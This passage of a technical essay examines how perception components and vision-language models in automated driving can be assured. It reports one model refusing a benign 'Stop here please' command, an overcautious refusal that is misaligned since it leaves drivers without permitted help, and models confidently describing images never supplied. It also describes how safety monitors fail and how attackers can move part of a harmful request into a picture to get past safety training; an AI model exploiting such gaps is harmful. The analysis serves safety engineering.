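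|---|---|---|
| ODIN against random noise, best and worst network | 95% | 0.5% and 99.8% |
| Three methods against other photographs | 95% | 46% to 72% |
| TaxiNet's guard, wrong headings | 34% | 11% |
| Lidar check on camera, within 10 m | 72% | 13% |
| Lidar check on camera, beyond 50 m | 24% | 17% |

The last three rows follow from published counts. TaxiNet's guard checked for errors of more than 5° or one metre, so testing it on wrong headings is slightly unfair. The lidar rows assume that the monitor rejects any camera detection that the lidar doesn't confirm.

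### Correcting an output instead of rejecting it

A monitor can also replace a doubtful report with a cautious one. Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse, to find the true states that could have produced a given report. Their program picks the riskiest of these, and the controller acts as if the car were in that state. If a car behind a lorry reports a gap of 30 metres, and the true gap could be anything from 22 to 35 metres, the controller brakes as if the gap were 22 metres.

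They tested this in a simulator on 54 combinations of road, weather and steering controller. With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With the real networks, the car crashed or left its lane in 45 runs, which were all the runs in fog and rain. The correction prevented failure in 33 of the 45, and the corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average. In the other 12, the true state wasn't among those the program considered possible.

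The 12 failures depended heavily on the steering controller. The correction rescued all 15 bad-weather runs with one controller, 12 with another, and only 6 with the third, although the perception networks and the correction were the same each time. A supplier who had tested the package only with the first controller would have had a perfect record to show a carmaker who used the third.

The method's proof also requires a command that is safe in one state to be safe in every less risky state. This holds for the gap to a lorry, because braking that is enough for a 22-metre gap is also enough for a 35-metre one. The condition is hard to meet for lane position, because a sharp left turn that keeps a car at the right-hand edge in its lane would take a car at the left-hand edge out of it.

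### What a monitor costs

A safety case that relies on a monitor needs evidence that the monitor works, which is hard to get. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of the detector's failures, testers need about 300 independent failures, all of them caught. If the detector fails once in 10,000 encounters, collecting that many takes about three million encounters. Testers can produce failures faster with artificial fog or noise, but the measured catch rate may not hold for failures in real conditions. It also has to hold for the failures that affect safety. A monitor that uses the same camera or training data as the detector, or the detector's own confidence, may fail on the same inputs.

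Monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. A monitor that catches 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly rejects 1% of the rest raises about ten false alarms for every real one. Whether that matters depends on the fallback. Taking another picture does little harm, as long as the next picture is different. Discarding a detection can be fatal, as with the construction worker whom SMIRK's autoencoder kept rejecting.

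Stopping the car lies in between, and simple arithmetic can show whether it prevents more crashes than it causes. Suppose a detector would cause a crash in 1 of 100,000 encounters, and a monitor prevents 90% of those crashes by stopping the car. The monitor then prevents nine crashes per million encounters. If it also stops the car unnecessarily in 1 of 1,000 encounters, and another driver rear-ends the car in 1 of 100 such stops, it causes ten crashes per million encounters.

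## Can a vision-language model be qualified as a perception component?

A detector's output always has the same form, so engineers can write a contract for the detector or check it against a lidar. A vision-language model (VLM) produces free text. When asked what is on the road, it might return "two cars and a cyclist", "light traffic" or "I can't help with that", and a planner can't use the last two.

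Most VLMs consist of three networks. The vision encoder cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each one into a list of numbers. The connector converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then uses the converted patches and the prompt to write an answer one word fragment at a time, choosing each fragment based on its probability given everything before it.

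LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, shrinks each picture to 336 pixels square and cuts it into 24 × 24 = 576 patches. A pedestrian 60 pixels tall in a photograph 1,600 pixels wide becomes less than 13 pixels tall, shorter than one patch. Newer models use more patches, but the language model has also learned from text what streets usually contain. It may write "car" because the patches show one or because most streets have cars, and the answer looks the same in both cases.

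### What makes it hard to assure

Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* that a carmaker that buys a general-purpose model has no say in its training and little access to its internals. They tested a system that turns a driver's spoken words into driving commands. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, returned a message that it could not assist with that request. Refusal is a type of failure that doesn't occur in detectors, which instead miss objects or report ones that aren't there.

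The prompt is effectively part of the component, so a safety case for a model such as GPT-4o means little unless it specifies the exact prompt. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend et al., 2026) tested GPT-4o on 2,320 photographs of 232 things that matter for an ODD, such as road markings, signs and weather. Recall ranged from 0.22 to 0.73 across nine prompts. The best prompt split the task among five imaginary experts and gave each one steps to reason through. A prompt that asked the model to re-evaluate its own answer scored 0.36, below the 0.40 for a plain list of labels. Each photograph had only one correct label and the test didn't penalise extra ones, so the five-expert prompt may have scored higher partly because it led the model to name more things.

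The provider can also change or withdraw the model. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* includes xAI's Grok 2 in its main test but not in a follow-up experiment, because the model was no longer available by then. A carmaker would notice a withdrawal, but may not notice if the provider updates a model without changing its name.

Speed is also a concern. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had four current models steer a real Toyota around a course of cones at low speed. The median time before each command ranged from 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These models had to choose a manoeuvre as well as perceive the scene, so they might produce a plain list of objects faster, but the detector in the stopped-car example delivers ten results a second.

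### A fixed prompt and a closed list

Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) show how to make a vision-language model testable in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*. They used one fixed prompt that listed the allowed answers: car, bus, truck, bicycle, motorcycle, pedestrian, and red, yellow or green traffic light. They also gave the model eight rules, such as ignoring pedestrians on pavements, naming an object as many times as it appears, and returning only a comma-separated list. A simple program can then compare the answer with the correct list.

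The team chose 1,000 daytime front-camera images of Boston from nuScenes. Earlier work had found label errors in such datasets, so two people labelled the images again under the same rules. The team reports perfect agreement, but each person labelled half of the images and then checked the other's half, and people who check an existing label tend to accept it.

The score for each image counts both kinds of error, which the team calls hallucinations:

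error rate = (objects missed + objects invented) ÷ all objects in the two lists combined

Suppose the street contains two cars and a pedestrian, and the model outputs "car, bus". It has missed a car and the pedestrian and reported a bus that isn't there. The combined list is car, car, pedestrian, bus, so the error rate is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%.

| | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with every object correct | 7.8% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
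| Average error rate | 73.3% | 50.8% | 41.0% |
| Objects invented | 1,418 | 154 | 252 |
| Objects missed | 2,862 | 2,123 | 1,591 |

All three models missed more objects than they invented, GPT-4o by almost 14 to 1. The prompt may explain some of this imbalance, because it told the models to leave out anything that wasn't clearly visible. A detector's developers can adjust the balance with its confidence threshold, but for these models it depends on how each one interprets "clearly", and the team tested no other wording.

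The share of fully correct images makes the models look worse than they are. A model that finds each object 90% of the time would find all the objects in only 43% of images that contain eight. But the test is also too lenient, because the lists contain no positions. If a model misses the car directly ahead and hallucinates one at the kerb, its list still matches. A planner would also need the positions to brake for the objects.

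A statistical test showed that the differences between the models were not due to chance. A team can therefore use this procedure to reject weak candidates, but not to accept the best one, because nobody derived a pass mark from a limit on crashes. The models are long superseded (GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-4.5-preview from early 2025), but the procedure works just as well on newer ones.

### Asking a model to check the answer

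Mahawatta Dona and colleagues also tried a run-time monitor built from language models. LLaVA listed the objects in each image five times. GPT-4o then judged whether each of the last four lists supported the first. The monitor accepted the first list if its average support was above one half.

The monitor accepted 62 of the 1,000 answers, and 57 of those were correct. It rejected 633 answers that the team counted as correct, so it accepted only 8% of the correct answers. A second run gave nearly the same result. These counts add up to 690 correct answers from LLaVA, but LLaVA had named every object correctly in only 78 images. Either the monitor's test used a looser standard or the table contains a mistake. Either way, a car with this monitor would have no usable list of objects for 94% of its images.

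A better checking model might accept more of the good answers, but agreement between answers is weak evidence that LLaVA hasn't missed something. If it overlooks the same pedestrian in a dark coat five times, the five lists agree. The monitor is also slow, because it needs at least two rounds of responses and a single response took about six seconds on average. A car at 50 km/h travels 83 metres in six seconds.

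### Right answers without the picture

Even a good score may not mean that a model can see. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, put 26,788 yes/no questions about 520 driving images to six open models from 2024 and 2025. A typical question is whether the driver should turn on the headlights. They then replaced the picture with a blank one, added artificial fog, rain or snow to clear scenes, reworded the questions, or negated them. The table gives percentages:

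| Model | Weather questions correct | Answers that changed with the weather | Negated weather questions correct | Junction questions correct | Spatial questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1 | 13.4 | 36.6 | 63.7 | 36.2 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7 | 39.3 | 48.6 | 71.1 | 69.3 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7 | 28.1 | 43.2 | 73.5 | 72.1 |
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 78.3 | 32.6 | 44.2 | 73.5 | 71.8 |
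| InternVL3 8B | 75.8 | 27.9 | 52.2 | 80.2 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2 | 34.2 | 73.4 | 78.9 | 78.8 |

The spatial questions ask where other road users are, what they will do next and how the car should respond. Qwen2.5-VL scored highest, at 78.8%, but it was right on 88.0% of the questions when the correct answer was "no" and only 51.3% when it was "yes". "No" must therefore have been the correct answer to about three quarters of the questions. A program that always answered "no" would score about 75%, higher than five of the six models did.

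On average, changing the weather changed 29% of the answers. Gangisetty and colleagues consider this too low, and Moondream's 13% suggests that it hardly reacts to fog. But a higher rate isn't always better, since light fog shouldn't change the answer to "Is there a traffic light?"

On the weather questions, the models were 78.5% to 87.1% consistent when the question was reworded, but only Qwen2.5-VL did clearly better than chance when it was negated. On the spatial questions, consistency under rewording was lower, at 55% to 61%. Sensitivity to wording matters less for a perception component than for a chatbot, because engineers can use a fixed prompt without negations, although they can't control the weather in which the component operates.

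When the picture was blank, the models often still gave confident driving advice, and Gangisetty and colleagues describe their performance on these questions as strong. Larger models also answer questions without the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six general and medical tests. Four leading models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The team also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray test. Without the X-rays, it outperformed radiologists on new questions from the same test.

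Suppose a model gets 80% of the questions right with the picture and 60% without it. If the picture never turns a right answer into a wrong one, the model needed the picture for 40 questions in every 100 and got 20 of them right. Its success rate on those questions is 50%, and most of its overall score comes from patterns in the test. Those patterns may not hold on another road, and they help least in unusual situations, such as a pedestrian on a motorway, when a car most needs its camera.

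A vision-language model (VLM) may also hide a camera failure. When Asadi and colleagues asked models about pictures they had not supplied, the models confidently described details of them more than 60% of the time. If the camera sends a black frame, a detector will probably report no objects, which the lidar data would contradict, but a VLM may report a plausible street.

Testers can prevent much of this by designing the questions well. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) used equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, so most models scored about 50% without the image, usually by answering "no" every time. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) phrased its questions so carefully that six open models fell to between 1% and 9% without the image. Testers can also drop the questions that models answer correctly without the image, but they may lose many questions that way. In *Teaching Vision-Language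 Models to Decline* (2026), 46% of 4,751 questions were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five models, though some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. The Gothenburg procedure would need only one more run, with 1,000 blank frames. A model that writes "car, car" for every blank frame would probably score some points in Boston traffic, and the team could subtract those points.

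### Newer models

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models, including the recent Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. They limited model size to about ten billion parameters because of in-car speed and computing demands. The five scored between 35% and 50% on questions about clean nuScenes images. Artificial glare reduced Qwen3.5's accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5%, but its confidence didn't fall. If the model was overconfident throughout, the published figures imply an average confidence of about 92% on clean images and 93% under glare. At those levels, a monitor that triggers on low confidence would hardly ever activate.

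Fog, blur and glare barely changed Qwen3.5's accuracy on questions from French driving-theory tests. The model may cope well with bad images, or it may be answering from traffic rules it learned in training. Running the test without the images would help show which explanation is right.

The largest current models are harder to judge. In *DrivingBench*, GPT-6 Astra completed the course on its second attempt, which is impressive for a model that probably had no special training in driving. But in 8 of the 11 attempts, the models identified the wrong side of a line of cones as the lane. GPT-5.6 Sol treated a cone's colour as a sign of which side it marked. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) is more encouraging. It tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on pictures that defy common sense, and in one part of the test, prior knowledge overrode the image for only two to four pictures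 per model. A safety case needs the rate at which such a model misses pedestrians on real streets, which neither study measures.

### Which of the earlier demands can a VLM meet?

A VLM can have a **defined ODD** like any other component. The Gothenburg images amount to a small one, covering Boston in daylight and without bad weather. The model's broad training doesn't mean it has to be tested in places where the car will never drive.

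A carmaker can't check the training data against AMLAS's four **data requirements** if the provider doesn't disclose those data. It can still control the verification data, but it needs new recordings because nuScenes has been public since 2019, and a model may have been trained on the test images. Asadi and colleagues found that mentioning a test's name in the prompt raised the models' accuracy.

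A **bound on the failure rate** is possible in principle, because the rule of three requires no knowledge of the component's internals, but the test would be hard to pass. In the stopped-car example, the detector can miss the car in 4.9% of frames and still meet the target of one crash per million miles, because it gets 55 chances during 5.5 seconds of braking. A VLM that takes six seconds to answer wouldn't finish one answer in that time. If the car had to rely on a single earlier answer, that answer could be wrong in only about one of 3.2 million encounters to meet the same target. The carmaker would also struggle to justify a Bayesian prior that shortens the test, because it knows so little about how the provider developed the model.

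**Stability under change** depends on who holds the model. A carmaker can store an open model and run the same file for years. The Gothenburg team recorded a code that identifies the exact build of LLaVA they used. With a hosted model, the carmaker needs the provider to promise to keep one version unchanged for as long as the cars are on the road. A changed prompt also counts as a new version and needs new tests, as the results of Ünal and colleagues show.

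So an open model that runs in the car comes closest to meeting these demands, but the open model was the least accurate of the three in the Gothenburg test. Feakins and colleagues found similar gaps when they built a safety argument for voice-controlled steering with a bought-in model. They had to mark parts of the argument as incomplete, including the goal for a safety monitor, because it was unclear how such a monitor would work.

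### The case for using one anyway

A detector has a fixed list of classes and may never have trained on an overturned lorry, while a VLM's training data probably included overturned lorries in both text and pictures. On PeSOTIF, the set of difficult street scenes, Google's Gemini 3, with no special training for the task, found more objects than either specialised detector, YOLOv5 or the newer RT-DETRv4. In natural bad weather, the leading VLMs' recall was over 25% higher than YOLOv5's and close to RT-DETRv4's.

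This result depended on rulers that the researchers drew along the edges of each image to help the models state positions. Without them, Gemini 3's mean average precision fell from 0.695 to 0.525, and RT-DETRv4 beat every VLM on every measure. Drawing a ruler takes almost no work, so I don't think this undermines the result, but the rulers belong in the safety case along with the prompt.

VLMs may also be closer to human performance than some headline figures suggest. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz, 2026) reports that the best of more than 25 models scored 57%, while people scored 65%. Those people watched short animations, but the models saw still frames in a grid. People who saw the grids scored 56% at most.

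VLMs are most promising where a miss does little harm. Ünal and colleagues judge a recall of 0.73 too low for checking the ODD on board, but good enough for auditing a route in advance, when people can correct the errors. On board, a VLM could be allowed to make the car more cautious, but never to remove an object that the detector has reported. As long as the safety case doesn't rely on what the VLM finds, it needs a bound only on the VLM's false alarms, not on its misses. GPT-4o invented 154 objects in 1,000 images. At one answer every six seconds, the car would slow down for an imaginary object about every 39 seconds. A newer model would need a far lower rate of false alarms, which the Gothenburg procedure could measure.

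## Do safe parts make a safe multimodal model?

A carmaker that can't qualify a VLM as a whole might try to assure its parts. Several models can share one vision encoder, so a supplier could test the encoder once and reuse the evidence in every model built around it. The language model could come with separate evidence that it refuses dangerous requests. This approach works only if good parts reliably make a good model, and experiments on both competence and harmful output suggest they often don't.

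### Good features, poor answers

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared vision encoders with VLMs built around them. They trained only the connector, so the encoder in each VLM was identical to the one they tested alone.

To test an encoder alone, they took the answer straight from its features. In the matching tasks, one picture has a marked point and a second picture has four candidates, and the direct method picks the candidate whose features are most similar to those of the marked point. For depth, they trained a small extra network to turn the features into a depth map. The complete VLM got the same pictures with a multiple-choice question, and then the same question with a blank picture. These are the percentages of correct answers for DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without any text:

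| Task | Encoder alone | Whole VLM | VLM, blank picture | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 50 |
| Same point in another light or from another angle | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 25 |
| Same part on another object | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 25 |
| Part with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 25 |
| Same art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 50 |
| Odd object out | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 25–33 |

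On the second task, the VLM did worse with the picture than without it, although its encoder had most of the answers.

Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information gets lost. They could still read the answers from the features at nearly every stage of the connector and the language model, though accuracy dropped sharply in the last layer on two tasks. Tuning the prompt hardly helped. When they fine-tuned one part at a time on 5,000 examples, tuning the language model helped most on nearly every task. So the information reaches the language model, but the model doesn't use it.

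These tests used Vicuna 1.5, a language model from 2023. The comparison also favours the encoder, because a researcher who knew the task wrote the procedure for reading its features, while the VLM also had to interpret the question. But Fu and colleagues found similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder to work with the rest of the model. A planner receives only the whole model's answer, even when the encoder's features are good.

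At least one newer model has the same gap. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on judging the slant of textured surfaces. A linear formula applied to the encoder's output recovered almost all the variation in slant (R² = 0.988), but the model's answers were poor until the researchers fine-tuned it.

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) suggests a reason why a VLM's answer can miss something its visual features contain. VLMs did much better at comparing things that have names than things that don't, even when the features contained enough information for both comparisons. Teaching a model made-up names for new shapes closed much of the gap. If this carries over to driving, a model could leave a tangle of fallen scaffolding out of its answer even when its features represent it clearly.

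An encoder's score doesn't even show which encoder to choose for a VLM. DINOv2 was the best of four encoders on five of the six tasks, but the VLM built on it wasn't the best on any of them.

### When the encoder is at fault

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) attributed errors to the vision encoder. Most open VLMs at the time used CLIP, which learned by matching pictures to captions. Tong and colleagues searched for pairs of pictures that CLIP encodes almost identically (a similarity above 0.95) but DINOv2 encodes very differently (below 0.6). They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

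People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model got credit for a pair of questions only if it answered both correctly, which guessing achieves 25% of the time. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%.

Tong and colleagues sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation and counting, and found that two VLMs built on CLIP tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. With only nine patterns, however, a measured correlation of 0.7 is consistent with a true correlation between about 0.07 and 0.93.

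Changing the encoder's output gives better evidence. When Tong and colleagues blended DINOv2's features with CLIP's in the VLM LLaVA, the share of correct pairs rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, but the instruction-following score fell from 81.8 to 75.8. Alternating the two sets of features instead gave 16.7% without that loss. In the newer LLaVA-1.5, alternating them raised the share of correct pairs by only 3.3 points and lowered the instruction-following score by two. The modified LLaVA still did worse than guessing, which fits the finding by Fu and colleagues that better features don't help much if the language model doesn't use them.

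Taken together, the two studies imply that a good encoder is necessary but not sufficient. The first half follows from simple logic. Let h(x) be the features of picture x and g the rest of the model:

if h(x<sub>1</sub>) = h(x<sub>2</sub>), then g(h(x<sub>1</sub>)) = g(h(x<sub>2</sub>))

If two pictures have identical features but need different answers to the same question, the model must get one of them wrong. But the pairs in *Eyes Wide Shut?* have similar features, not identical ones, so a later layer may still be able to use the difference. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, dispute that paper's diagnosis and find the encoders mostly proficient, except on spatial tasks. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) weakened the processing of object parts inside the encoder and found that the language model could make up for some of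 the damage. So the encoder can leave some of the processing to the language model, as long as it keeps the information needed.

A supplier can therefore use an encoder test to reject a VLM but not to approve one. If the encoder produces the same features for a street with a distant pedestrian as for an empty street, no language model can detect the pedestrian from those features. If the features differ, the VLM may still miss the pedestrian.

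Recognising what is in the street isn't enough either. Gangisetty and colleagues asked six open models questions about junctions. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 did almost equally well at recognising things such as traffic lights and pedestrians (87.0% and 86.7%), but on questions about hazards, Qwen2.5-VL scored 56.6% and InternVL3 scored 80.9%. A carmaker that compared only their recognition scores would have missed this difference.

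### Harmless picture, harmless words

For harmful output, the equivalent hope is that a safe picture and a safe request lead to a safe answer. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, give a household example in which a photograph shows a bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner, and the user asks for help cleaning the bathroom with both. Mixing them releases chlorine gas. Neither the photograph nor the request is dangerous by itself:

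| Picture | "Help me clean with both of these" | "What do these cost?" |
|---|---|---|
| Bleach and acidic toilet cleaner | Dangerous | Harmless |
| Window cleaner and a sponge | Harmless | Harmless |

A picture filter and a text filter can both be perfect and still return "safe" in all four cases. A rule that uses only their two outputs then can't block the dangerous combination without blocking the others. A car that takes spoken commands has the same problem. The request "stop here, please" and a picture of a railway crossing are each harmless, but stopping on the crossing is dangerous.

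*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (Wang et al., 2024) introduces SIUO, a test built from such cases. One pairs a view from a rooftop with a request for encouragement to explore new worlds, which may come from someone thinking of suicide. Commercial safety filters rated about 95% of the inputs as harmless, but GPT-4V gave a safe answer in only 53% of 167 cases, and the median for the other 14 models was 24%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are better evidence of the problem than of how current products perform.

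*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger study from a team at Apple, tested eleven models on 8,187 combinations of real pictures and text. According to *VLSU Plugin*, a summary by Promptfoo, which sells testing software, models often judged a single picture or text correctly more than 90% of the time, but their accuracy fell to between 20% and 55% when they had to consider both together. In 34% of the errors, the model had correctly judged the picture and the text separately.

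These figures can't all describe the same samples. If a model is wrong about at most 10% of pictures and 10% of texts, it is wrong about at least one of them in at most 20% of samples. With a joint accuracy of 55% or less, more than half of its errors would have to occur in samples where both separate judgements were right. The 34% figure probably also covers easier samples, in which one part is openly harmful. It is still useful, because no test of the model's separate judgements could have caught those errors.

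### Safety training that doesn't carry over

Developers often train the language model to refuse dangerous requests before they attach the vision encoder. Wang and colleagues think open models did worse than commercial ones partly because developers of open models often align only the language part.

Adding vision to a language model changes the input it receives. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) trained small classifiers on text-only requests to tell safe ones from unsafe ones using the model's internal values. With pictures added to the requests, the classifiers' accuracy in the middle layers fell by about 30 percentage points, to about 60%. They labelled about 70% of the unsafe requests as safe, because adding a picture moved the internal values towards those typical of safe text.

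The change also shows in the answers. *MSTS* (2025) contains 400 unsafe prompts that combine a picture with text. It also tested two VLMs on text-only versions of these prompts, and both responded unsafely more often to the versions with pictures. Attackers can exploit this weakness by moving part of a request into a picture. In models that also produce pictures, the gap can appear in the output. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model aligned on text alone could still generate unsafe images.

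Some tests make the problem look solved. *VLSBench* (2024) found that simple training on text was enough to do well on several popular multimodal safety tests, because the text already revealed the danger. A high score on such a test is evidence about the language model, and the supplier probably already had that evidence. In *CSR-Bench*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that apparently safe behaviour can depend on cues in the picture or the text alone, and they build their test so that a model needs both.

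Further training can also make earlier evidence about a model's vision out of date. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) compared a VLM with a version trained to control a robot. Depth was harder to read from the robot version at all 36 layers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was about 0.04 at its smallest, in the middle of the network, and 0.25 at the last layer. A supplier who had measured depth accuracy before that training would have to measure it again.

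### Merging sensors early or late

A car that combines a camera and a lidar faces the same choice between separate parts and a single whole. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and a fixed rule merges the two lists of objects. If the rule keeps every object that either detector reports, two limits follow:

missed objects ≤ the smaller of the two detectors' misses

false detections ≤ the sum of the two detectors' false detections

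Both limits hold however strongly the detectors' errors are correlated. In the nuScenes counts by Cao and colleagues, the better of the two detectors missed 15.6% of objects within 10 metres, so the merged list can't miss more than that. It would have missed 5.2%. If the rule instead keeps only objects that both detectors report, false detections can't exceed the smaller of the two detectors' false-detection counts, but misses can reach the sum of both detectors' misses.

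Each detector can therefore have its own safety case, and a short proof connects the two cases. The proof assumes that the merging software never discards an object when it matches reports. Engineers can test that software separately, because it is an ordinary program that takes lists and returns lists.

In early fusion, two encoders turn the camera picture and the lidar points into features, and one network uses both sets of features to produce a single list of objects. This can be more accurate, since a few lidar points and a faint outline may together reveal a pedestrian whom separate camera and lidar detectors would both miss. But the camera encoder has no miss rate to measure, because it outputs features rather than a list of objects, and nobody can label a picture with the "correct" features. Engineers also train all the networks together, so the features may change meaning with every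 retraining.

The limit on misses no longer holds either, so adding a sensor can make the car worse at detecting pedestrians. For example, if the network has learned to use the lidar for position and the camera to decide whether something is a person, a frozen camera image can make it miss a pedestrian whom a lidar detector would have found.

Testers can look for this by running the fused network with one sensor blank, frozen, delayed or slightly out of position, and comparing the result with a detector that uses only the remaining sensor. They can reasonably require the fused network to do no worse. Fu and colleagues' blank-picture tests apply the same idea to VLMs. On two of the matching tasks, the model failed in the opposite way, by doing better without the picture.

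In the University of Waterloo's tests, UniAD and ST-P3, which both combine features from several cameras, reacted differently to camera failures. Testing each camera on its own wouldn't have revealed this difference, so testers have to run the whole network.

The number of tests grows quickly with the number of sensors. A car with six cameras, five radars and a lidar has 12 ways to lose one sensor, 66 ways to lose two and 4,095 ways to lose at least one. Dirt, fog and delay add more cases. Engineers can blank sensors at random during training so that the network learns to cope, but they still need the tests to check whether it has.

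### When properties of parts add up

Late fusion works because it meets two conditions, and none of the other examples meets both. First, the information passed between the parts has a defined meaning, so a tester can check each part separately. Second, the properties of the parts guarantee the property wanted for the whole system in every permitted combination.

| Where engineers divide the system | What passes across | Can a tester check it alone? | Does the joint property follow? |
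|---|---|---|---|
| Two detectors and a fixed merging rule | Lists of objects | Yes | Yes, within the limits above |
| VLM and planner, with a closed list of answers | List of objects | Yes | Yes, if a contract covers position, timing and misses |
| Vision encoder and language model | Features | Only with an added readout | No, good features can lead to wrong answers |
| Camera encoder and lidar encoder | Features | Only with an added readout | No, the network may depend on both |
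| Picture filter and text filter | "Safe" or "unsafe" | Yes | No, the danger can lie in the combination |

The filters show that a clear interface isn't enough. Engineers could define "safe" precisely, test each filter separately and find no errors, and the bathroom example would still get through. To stop it, the filters have to pass on more than a verdict. If one reports "bleach and acid" and the other reports "use both", a simple rule can block the request, but only if somebody has listed that danger.

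For the VLMs tested here, the smallest part that can have a useful positive case is the whole model with its prompt and its list of allowed answers. The parts into which the model is usually divided don't meet both conditions.

### Testing and retraining the whole

Developers can test combinations directly. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) starts with a picture and a question that a model answers correctly. It alters the picture slightly and rewords the question, then tests each change alone and both together. If the model passes with each change alone but fails with both, the combination caused the failure. A second model checks that the correct answer hasn't changed. In the main experiment, people agreed with 89% to 95% of the failures it confirmed.

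On Qwen3-VL, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method found between 112 and 250 such failures per 1,000 joint tests. These counts don't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, because the method generates altered inputs and chooses combinations to find failures. They do show that passing both single tests is weak evidence that the pair will pass a joint test.

Many of these failures are less mysterious than they sound. Duan and colleagues measured the margin by which a model prefers the right answer to the wrong one, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the margin is 3 for the original input, 1 with only the picture changed and 1 with only the question changed. Each change costs 2 points, so both together should give:

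1 + 1 − 3 = −1

The model then gives the wrong answer, although neither change alone was enough to cause the error. Adding the two effects explains 83.5% of the joint failures for which Duan and colleagues had scores. In the other 16.5%, the sum still predicted the right answer, so the failure came from an interaction between the changes.

So testers who record margins instead of just passes and failures could predict many joint failures from separate tests. They would also need to know how often the sum predicts a failure that doesn't happen, and a commercial model's scores may not be available. A fixed prompt rules out rewording, but a car that takes spoken commands can't rely on one.

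Developers can also restore the missing ability through training. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) found that VLMs classified pictures much worse than CLIP models did, but matched them when trained on enough data. *DepthLM* fine-tuned VLMs to estimate distances as accurately as specialised vision models, without changing their architecture. These results weaken any claim that a language model can't make good use of visual features, but they don't support the separate safety case for the encoder, because they come from testing the complete model after training.

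Training also helps with harmful combinations. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to ask the user a question when a request could be read in a safe or a dangerous way. Compared with their earlier method, the average safety score rose from 76.2 to 82.8, and needless refusals on one test fell from 38.4% to 19.7%.

Their trigger makes the model ask when the average of two scores, its uncertainty and an estimate of the risk, reaches 0.65. If the risk is at its maximum of 1 but the uncertainty is only 0.2, the average is 0.6 and the model doesn't ask. Cai and colleagues criticise older methods that rely on uncertainty because a model can be confident about a dangerous assumption, but with these settings their trigger can miss that case too.

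### Evidence from inside the model

A model's internal activations could, in principle, show whether it has combined the picture and the text. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) used scenes and requests that reveal the danger only in combination. A simple readout from the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B ranked the dangerous combinations correctly about 96% of the time. At the last layer before the answer, this fell to 83%, slightly below the 86% from a baseline that joined separate readings of the picture and the text.

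This is good evidence that the model has the joint information at some point, but not that the model acts on it, and the paper makes no claim about how the mechanism works. Fu and colleagues could read correct answers from successive layers of models whose own answers were no better than chance. Those models would have passed a safety case that relied on such a readout alone.

Engineers can use the information that a model neglects. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) highlighted the parts of a picture that a model's deeper layers attended to, and accuracy rose in four families of VLMs without further training. A readout from the middle layers could also serve as a run-time monitor that blocks an answer when it detects danger. This monitor would need its own tests on pictures and text together, since the classifiers trained on text alone failed when pictures were added.

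The same approach works for perception. A carmaker can attach a small network to the encoder and send its output straight to the planner. In the depth task, that kind of readout was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the complete VLM. Testers could label and measure this output too, so it could have a component-level safety case. But the carmaker would be back to a conventional detector with a fixed set of outputs, without the language model's broad knowledge of unusual objects.

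## What safety case is possible when one model both sees and acts?

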